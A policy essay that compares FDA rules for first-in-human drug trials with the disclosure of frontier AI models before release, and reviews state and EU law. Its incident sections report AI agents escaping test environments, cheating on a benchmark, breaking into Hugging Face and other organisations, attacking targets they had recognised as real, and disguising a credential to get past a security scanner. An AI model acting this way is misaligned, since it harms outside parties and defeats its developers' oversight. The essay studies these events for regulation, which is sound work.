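In a 2016 trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, six healthy volunteers took 50 milligrams a day of the drug, which blocks an enzyme in the brain. Earlier groups had taken smaller amounts without serious harm. After the fifth dose one man fell ill and went to hospital, where he later died. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms. French regulators had seen the animal studies and the plan for raising the dose. Their expert committee later thought that the drug had probably acted on something other than its target, and criticised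 the choice of doses far above the amount needed to block the enzyme. Reviewers could have challenged that part of the plan. Government inspectors also faulted Biotrial, which ran the trial, for giving the remaining volunteers another dose the next morning without finding out how ill the man was, and for taking three more days to alert the regulator. Biotrial disputed the criticism.

Four disasters in 23 years is few compared with the about 1,400 new INDs that FDA's drug centre receives a year. But they became famous because they were so severe, and they are little evidence of how often trials cause lesser injuries.

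### The price of a filing

Most of the burden of an IND comes from preparing to file, not from the 30-day review. An IND runs from a few hundred to a few thousand pages, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), a report in which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues for easier first trials. The report puts the whole path to a first human dose at 18 to 24 months and says FDA's formal review is not the main reason it takes that long.

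Manufacturing takes up much of that time. FDA allows lighter manufacturing standards for phase 1, but its guidance is vague enough that many sponsors apply nearly commercial ones. For a new cell therapy, developing and validating one potency test can take six months to a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though FDA does not formally require that validation before an IND. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), by the official then running its biologics centre, blames unclear guidance and says that sponsors "routinely over-submit data" because they fear holds. That fear leads sponsors to run tests that FDA does not require, though it also leads them to prepare properly.

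*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) is a plan to speed up early research from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent. It gives the average time from requesting a preliminary meeting with FDA to filing the IND as 380 days. Sponsors often wait up to 60 days for the meeting. After filing, ethics review and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months, though IFP estimates about six for the two together. Developers would need to do some of the work before filing under any rule, because a sensible company would make sure it could manufacture a drug consistently before giving it to people. The 380 days are therefore an upper limit on the delay FDA's requirements cause before filing, and the actual delay is probably well below it.

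IFP estimates that small companies without revenue typically spend about $2 million a month. At that rate, a six-to-twelve-month delay costs them $12–24 million, several times the price of most phase 1 trials.

Sponsors have also moved trials abroad. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021, and Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026) cites an FDA estimate that the American share has fallen by about 10% since 2015. The 30-day wait is a poor explanation for this, because China's new fast track takes 30 working days, which is longer than FDA's 30 calendar days, and its older timeline was 60. Chinese hospitals, however, can enrol patients two to three times faster. Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of FDA's cancer divisions, told BioSpace that FDA was "not the primary source of most delays" and that the main delays arose at trial sites (*Biotech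 leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*).

### Australia's notification scheme

Australia has tried something close to an idea that most respondents rejected when FDA raised it in 1981: leaving the first review to ethics committees. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor tells the national regulator about the trial, but the regulator does not assess the data beforehand. A human research ethics committee at or serving the trial site examines the science as well as the ethics, including the animal results, the choice of dose and the manufacturing. (Some high-risk biological treatments need the regulator's approval instead.)

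Most of the comparison below comes from IFP, which relied heavily on interviews with executives and investors because few data are public.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the safety evidence first | FDA, with a separate ethics board | An ethics committee |
| What the regulator receives | A full IND | A short online form with the investigators' brochure and trial plan |
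| Choice of drug candidate to first dose | About 26.5 months | About 19 months |
| Cost of a phase 1 trial | $1.4–6.6 million | $1.2–2.5 million |
| Who reviews changes to the trial | FDA and the ethics board | The ethics committee |
| Contracts with hospitals | Negotiated one by one | A common agreement |

HHS says that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final protocol. The lighter filing explains only part of Australia's advantage. Australia also refunds 43.5% of small companies' research costs, and its common contract would save time under any system of review. But IFP attributes six to nine months of the time saved to simpler manufacturing requirements, the largest single saving.

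On safety, IFP says that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of worse outcomes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because serious injuries in early trials are so rare that one system could be considerably better at preventing them without the difference showing up, especially if nobody has compared matched trials. A committee's review may also be as good as a regulator's, in which case the Australian record supports early independent review but not necessarily review by the state. The record doesn't show that notice alone is enough, because no Australian trial starts on notice alone.

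### Reform in 2025 and 2026

American officials have begun to borrow from this model, but so far they have not changed the 30-day review period. In December 2025 FDA issued draft guidance that would reduce animal safety studies for monoclonal antibodies, and it later issued drafts on alternatives to animal testing and on some cancer drugs. TGN1412 was also a monoclonal antibody, and the monkey studies of it were falsely reassuring. Dropping uninformative animal tests would not necessarily make trials more dangerous, but reviewers would then depend more on other evidence, such as experiments with human cells. HHS says it will consider how well scientists understand a drug's target.

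In June 2026 FDA clarified what manufacturing data a first trial needs. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) claims that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only those data. If the claim is right, much of the delay from the IND requirement came from uncertainty about the rule, which FDA could have cleared up at any time without new legislation.

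FDA's pilot with outside research institutions does not change the formal review. The 30 days still begin only when the complete filing arrives (Wicks, 2026, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). FDA also wants sponsors to start ethics review and hospital contracts while it reads the filing, and sees some of the largest time savings in that overlap.

The outside institutions only advise, but FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) says that sponsors are expected to pay them directly after the pilot, and that FDA might later certify them. That brings back the 1983 worry about private reviewers depending on the companies they review. In its comment *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed but accepted that such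 partnerships could improve filings.

FDA has proposed to Congress an alternative to the IND called the "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway", which has almost the same name as Australia's scheme. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the proposed pathway as an optional route that uses existing preclinical data and non-animal tests. Some members of Congress would rather make it less attractive for companies to take their trials abroad. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) mentions a proposal to stop FDA from considering certain Chinese trial data in support of an IND.

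### Notice, wait, hold and continuing reports

The four parts of the IND rule have different records, and the case for *notice* is the strongest. Australia gave up advance review by the regulator but still requires notice. A regulator that knows who is running a trial can trace the drug when something goes wrong, which FDA could not do with thalidomide. The burden of giving notice depends on how much it must contain and how clearly the regulator explains what is required.

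The wait itself takes up only about one of the 26 months that IFP counts. It gives reviewers time to find a missing stopping rule or a badly chosen dose, but they can't find a hazard that the available tests don't detect. Sponsors also tend to wait longer than the law requires. They can change a running trial without waiting for FDA's reply, yet HHS reports that many hesitate because they don't know whether FDA has finished its review. HHS plans an online tracker to tell them.

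FDA regularly uses its power to impose a *hold*, and about half of the first-time filings it stopped in 2013 went ahead within a year after corrections. Those corrections are the best evidence that review improves trials, but they don't show how many injuries it prevents. FDA also depends on researchers to report problems. It could have stopped the Pennsylvania trial before Gelsinger's infusion if the researchers had reported the earlier liver reactions as the plan required.

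That makes continuing reports as important as the original filing, and the four cases suggest that these reports are the weakest part of the system. Doctors may explain away an early injury, or a research team may not pass it on. Even a report filed on time can come too late for people in the same trial. FDA gives a sponsor seven days to report a life-threatening reaction, but in Rennes other participants received their next dose the morning after the first man went to hospital. Only the staff at the site could have prevented that, by following a rule to stop dosing until they knew what was wrong with him.

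## What happens with AI models before public release

An IND-style rule for AI makes sense only if a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. In 2025 the argument that this could happen was mostly theoretical. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have acknowledged that models they were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

### How use inside the company differs

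Customers usually reach a frontier model through an interface that limits what it can do and records its use. The developer has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added filters. Inside the company these limits are often looser, as Kwon and Casper describe. Researchers may work with a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with any request. The model may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, which it can then use with little human involvement.

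An employee could use this access to cause harm with the model, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written instruction. Outsiders would probably not notice, because only staff can use the model. When a company sells a model, by contrast, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whatever the company publishes.

Companies also have reason to give their strongest models the most sensitive work, such as analysing detailed data on users' behaviour or speeding up AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, has a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They conclude that decisions made during internal deployment determine which models customers get later, and how soon. It also becomes hard to say what a reviewer should review when a model can change the code it depends on and start its successor's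 training run.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used AI systems internally with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but they acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

### The dangers that METR and Apollo described

An early argument on this subject is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most products mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing a car or a toy before sale is early enough. METR gave clinical trials of medical devices as another example of such testing. A powerful AI model, however, can harm people who have never used it, and METR described three ways this could happen before release. Someone could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision)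 could pursue a goal nobody had given it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

Unlike the other two dangers, theft remains a risk after a developer stops using the model, because the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist. The risk therefore begins during training, and a safety test just before release does little to reduce it. For the other two dangers, METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

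Stix and colleagues focused on two outcomes. In the first, a company automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues its own goals. The model could use its position to gather resources while staff rely on its work. In the second, AI speeds up research inside one company so much that the company gains enormous power before the public or the government notices, which could threaten democratic institutions.

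They also looked at how other industries control dangerous work before a product reaches the market. New drugs were among their examples, but they paid most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The drug comparison is weaker because the IND rules mainly protect trial subjects, who have usually agreed to take part, whereas the people an unreleased AI model might harm generally don't know that anyone is testing it.

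### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so internal use must have begun no later than about mid-March. From April, selected outside organisations also had access, but the public did not.

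A disclosure duty that began with the announcement would have required nothing during those six weeks, even though the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to restrict the model were presumably much the same in March. A duty that began with public release would not have applied even in April.

Maheshwari and colleagues describe the gap between a model's first internal use and its release, which can last weeks or months, as time for safety testing, evaluation and further work on the model. A long gap can therefore be a sign of caution, but it still leaves outsiders unaware of a model that its developer may already consider too dangerous to sell.

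### The incidents of 2026

The table sorts the main incidents by stage. The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those for OpenAI come mostly from its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those for Google come from two press accounts, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* and Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

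| Stage | What happened | Who was affected | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In May, OpenAI research models got onto the internet without permission | Hugging Face and some users, whose exposed login tokens the models used | Public account on 26 August |
| Testing | From April, Claude models broke into real systems | Three organisations | Anthropic told two of them on 27 July and the public on 30 July |
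| Testing | In May, Google's Gemini broke into real systems | Three companies | The public learned in September |
| Testing | On 11–13 July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and holders of accounts on four other services | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Testing | By 19 July, OpenAI models had taken control of part of the company's own research systems | OpenAI | Outline on 21 July, details on 26 August |
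| Internal deployment | Some weeks before 20 July, OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | Mainly OpenAI | Public account on 20 July |

#### From a training run to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began in training. In May, some of OpenAI's agents received tasks they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. On 12 May, one of them left a note asking for a missing file in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store's software to reach the internet.

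A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand its significance. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two further chances to intervene. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then repaired the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

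In the test that led to the attack, models must exploit weaknesses in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material and broke in to look for it. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They continued because published descriptions of the test suggested that the grader also checked how a model had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from days of further intrusion.

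OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not discover until 20 July that their own models were probably the attackers. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

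Outside investigators have checked part of this account. METR (2026) had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much for people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". It also warned that its data left out some relevant activity.

#### The breaches at Anthropic and Google

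After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. In each of these tests, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

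Four of the runs involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It had noted that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but then reasoned its way back to treating the setting as a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it found signs that the target was real.

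Google's cases in May were similar. Irregular ran the test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and someone had left the internet connection open. Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login details from public repositories in the other two. Google says Gemini stopped each time once it recognised the systems as real. Irregular was also involved in incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Because the same contractor's mistakes account for several of these cases, they are not independent evidence of how often models break out of tests.

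#### A model that staff were already using

Only the last case in the table came to light because employees were using a model for work. OpenAI had given limited access to a model that could work for very long periods without supervision. In May, the company had announced that this model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and reported back to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, after a security scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner.

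OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even when each step looks acceptable. Then it restored limited access.

The model's best-documented effect outside the company came from an evaluation. OpenAI had asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat service. The task was based on a public contest whose instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted there as well. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and several later record-breaking entries built on it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak was harmless, and perhaps even useful to the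 contestants, but OpenAI would have had no better way to recall a dangerous discovery.

### Why outsiders learned so late

Three days after it identified the last of the incidents, Anthropic notified the two organisations it could reach. Some of the break-ins had happened in April, about three months or more earlier, and neither organisation had noticed. Nine days after the first break-in, OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible. OpenAI's public statement came eight weeks after the first internet access that its staff saw in May.

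Much of this time passed before the people who could have issued a warning knew what had happened. The records existed, but nobody had examined them closely enough or passed the warning to the right person. A deadline for incident reports would have done little to shorten that part of the delay, and FDA's seven-day limit for drug reactions has the same weakness.

Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, but the public heard of them in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities, and it saw no need for a public announcement because the companies had suffered no harm. CNA explained in September that American law contains no broad duty to publish dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. OpenAI also took months to reveal that its agents had broken into RubyGems,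 a software distribution service, in May.

Publicity helped uncover other incidents. Anthropic says OpenAI's first statement prompted its own search, which began two days later. Irregular's warning to Google also came after the news about Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, the organisations that Claude had broken into might still not know. Drug sponsors must report serious safety findings to all their investigators, but nobody had a similar duty to warn other developers that test environments were leaking.

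### Testing, internal use and release

Most of the cases arose in training or testing, before anyone relied on the model for work, so a disclosure duty that began with internal deployment could have come too late for them. If the duty began only at release, it might never have applied to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model.

The stages overlapped, though. A small number of OpenAI's staff were already using that research model in their own work when it attacked Hugging Face. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that some customers apparently already had, but OpenAI was testing it without the filters that protect the commercial version. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the evaluators had not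 clearly told it how it could use the internet.

The table does not establish that testing is more dangerous than internal use. In cybersecurity tests, testers instruct models to attack targets, usually with some safeguards switched off, and the tests leave transcripts that investigators can search later. A model that misbehaves during ordinary office work may leave a less obvious trail. Companies also largely decide which incidents to describe publicly, and Google's incident would probably have stayed private if a newspaper had not asked.

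### Reasons to be less alarmed

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). This fairly describes most of what happened at Anthropic and Google, where someone had left a connection open. It does not fit OpenAI's case, because the company had tried to isolate its models and they used a previously unknown flaw to get out. It also does not fully excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

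For a disclosure rule, the difference may matter less than Anthropic suggests. FDA can put a trial on hold merely because its plan lacks a safeguard, and a test can be unsafe even if the model behaves well. But a regulator who read only Anthropic's plan would probably have missed the problem, because both Anthropic and Irregular thought the test had no internet access.

The incidents were also rare, at least at Anthropic, where they occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. They did far less damage than METR and Stix and colleagues feared. None of the cases in the table involved a stolen model or an employee with a secret plan, although people who steal or misuse models would try to avoid discovery. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports METR's warning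 about agents that act in ways nobody intended, but it has little bearing on METR's other two warnings.

OpenAI argues that limited internal use makes models safer because it reveals failures that tests miss. Its long-running model is a good example. After adding the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before. OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low severity, including a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but without the internal trial it might have released the model with the original fault.

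Public release creates new dangers because very large numbers of people can then try to misuse the model, and the developer knows little about most of them. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for hacking or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, but it also wanted earlier checks.

Developers currently put some of their strongest protections on the released versions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI says that its production systems would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The companies ran the tests without these protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become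 more capable.

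## Which stages before release current AI disclosure rules reach

No American law requires a developer to tell a regulator before its staff start using a new frontier model. But California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. A regulator usually gets the summary after the use has begun, so the gap in American law is mostly one of timing. European law may also cover internal use, but lawyers disagree about how far.

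### What counts as deployment in California

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train such a model. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

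Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Employees are not third parties, so a company could run its whole research programme on a model without deploying it. Giving a few chosen customers access does count as deployment, so California's rule applies somewhat earlier than public release. For example, if Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview for their own work in April 2026, Anthropic had deployed it under this definition, although the public had no access.

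Access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can give an unreleased model to METR or to a testing contractor such as Irregular without deploying it. This exception is sensible, since developers might otherwise delay outside testing until their paperwork was ready. But a security firm that tries a new model on its own software and reports the model's faults to the developer is both using and evaluating the model, and the developer has to decide which purpose is primary. The statute also does not settle whether a sister company is a third party. It defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue.

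A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only include contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. Because the report can be published at deployment, nobody outside the company is guaranteed time to read it first.

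### "Extensively" and the quarterly summaries

SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, one of the three dangers METR described in 2025.

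The framework also covers how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Legislators did not define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper treat as the threshold at which obligations begin. They call the lack of a definition a critical ambiguity because the test could be how long staff use a model, how many of them use it, or how much they rely on its output.

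The text supports a narrower criticism, because "extensively" appears only in the item about the company's own decision process. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries to the state have no such qualifier. A developer whose framework counted only very wide use as "extensive" would still owe the summaries. It could, however, postpone its own formal review until a model was already in wide internal use. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "extensively".

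A large developer must send the summaries in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the developer informs the office in writing. The law thus requires summaries at set times, whereas an IND is due before a particular event.

If a company files summaries on 31 March and 30 June, and its engineers start using a new model on 5 April, the first summary likely to mention the model arrives 86 days later. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks or more, a period that could easily have fallen between two such summaries.

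A developer also partly controls what there is to summarise, because it decides in its framework when to assess its models. The framework must cover internal use and the developer must follow it, but a developer that assessed its internal models once a year would have little new to report in most quarters.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. Only large developers have to publish a framework or send summaries, and a company that keeps its models to itself may have no customers and little revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model only for its own research could fall below the threshold of $500 million a year, unless an affiliate's revenue put it above. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would have almost no other duties under the law until it gave someone else access.

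### Which incidents a developer must report

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply at every stage, and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

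The definition is narrow, however. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but under the law a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The last category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner, comes close to qualifying, though OpenAI could argue that the episode did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude attacked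 injured nobody, so they too would have to fit this category. Claude's attacks fit it badly, because Claude was attacking outsiders and not trying to deceive Anthropic. On a literal reading, California's deadline may not have applied to any of the main incidents of 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York first passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced the text with one much closer to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as California does, with the same exception for developing and evaluating a model. It also has the same transparency report requirement and leaves "extensively" undefined. Unlike California, New York requires a developer to describe its practices "in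 detail".

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes it as the third state law of this kind. The amended text of New York's law does not require a covered model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, although the article says it does. The exception to "deploy" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers access for "researching" the model. That probably helps academics who study unreleased models, but a company could interpret it to cover a partner whose research is commercial.

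The three laws differ mainly in whom they identify and how quickly news must travel.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives the summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
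| Replacing the quarterly schedule | The developer decides | The office must agree | The agency must agree |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Statement identifying the developer | None | Before developing or operating a model, renewed every two years | Before developing or operating a model, renewed every year |
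| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The identifying statement is the closest thing American law has to a filing before internal use. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current one. But its listed contents are only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer files it once and then renews it, however many models it trains. Kwon and Casper point out that in New York the regulator learns from registration which companies to watch, but not what they are running.

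Under both statutes, the statement must contain all the information that the state office requires. An official might read that as permission to ask for a list of models in internal use, which would not require a new kind of filing. A developer would probably answer that the legislature had already specified the statement's contents.

RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and Illinois requires its statement only for activity in that state. A model trained and used in California could fall outside both laws until someone in New York or Illinois worked with it.

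Illinois also requires an annual audit, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks, reports and summaries, so the audit extends to internal use. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. To limit the kind of dependence that critics feared in private reviewers of INDs, Illinois forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit takes place after the use it examines, by up to a year.

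### What a state learns from a summary

The quarterly filings are summaries, and the three states do not require developers to attach the underlying test results, methods or logs. Unlike FDA's toxicologists, who get full tabulations of animal data, a state official mostly has to accept the developer's account. Developers can be penalized for materially false or misleading statements, but in New York the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the largest developers' revenue.

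Kwon and Casper raise a second problem, which is that internal models change continuously. They describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be much more capable, though each change was minor, and the company decides which changes are large enough to count. Customer-facing products need some stability because customers build on them, whereas an internal model can split into several variants, none of which has a launch date.

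California also protects employees who report concerns if they assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on its investigation. They might be the only source of information about a model the developer never releases, but as Kwon and Casper observe, they must first recognise a problem and then be willing to risk their careers.

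The public learns less than the states do, because all three states exempt the summaries on internal use from public-records laws. From 2027 California will publish anonymised annual reports on critical incidents and on the concerns that protected employees have reported, but the law does not require one on the summaries. New York's annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss internal use in general terms.

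### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI models and AI systems under partly different rules, and the dispute over internal use comes from that difference. A model is the trained network, while a system combines the model with an interface, tools and permissions so that a person can use it.

The EU AI Act covers a system when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a company that sets up an AI system for its own staff in the EU seems to be covered. For general-purpose models, however, the scope provision in Article 2(1)(a) refers only to placing on the market. A company could therefore argue that the rules for models do not apply to a model it uses only internally, even if its staff use it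 heavily.

Apollo Research sets out this objection and finds it unpersuasive. Staff at a frontier company use a model through a system that the company has built around it and given access to code and servers. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper reason the same way and conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work.

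The argument has two weak points. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not themselves create duties, so a court might hesitate to widen a law's scope based on one. Lawyers also summarise this recital differently. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the model counts as placed on the market when the provider places the finished system on the market. Freshfields, another law firm, writes that putting the system into service is enough, and only this wider version could cover a system that never leaves the company.

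The European Commission's guidelines cover some internal use. According to Freshfields, their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. By implication, a model used only for other internal work is not covered. A model that analyses European users' private data would probably meet the test. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe is a harder case. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, and the Commission could reply that they clearly now depend on it.

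Kwon and Casper think developers could not rely on the research exclusions for ordinary internal use either. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. They read that exclusion as ending when staff begin to use a system for real work. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, such as a model trained to misbehave so that safety researchers can study it. That does not cover using a model to develop the next commercial product.

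Geography may matter more than any of this, because the own-use argument concerns systems that a company puts into service in the EU. Most frontier developers are American, and a company could limit a new model to its staff in California for the first few months. The Act might then apply only if the model's output fed into a European product.

The question became more urgent after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) started from that case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a September article on the legal site Lawfare, and argued that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. She warned companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. That is sound advice for a compliance department, but her reading of the law remains untested, because it depends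 on a recital and on examples in guidelines.

### When the EU expects to hear about a model

Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports the Commission's view that, if the Act does cover a model, its duties start with the large pre-training run and last for the model's whole lifecycle. Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold of 10^25 training operations, at which the law presumes systemic risk. A developer can usually predict this from its training plan, so the Commission can receive the notice before anyone uses the model. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what staff will do with it. Whether this duty applies to a model that the developer never means to sell is open to the same dispute as the Act's other duties.

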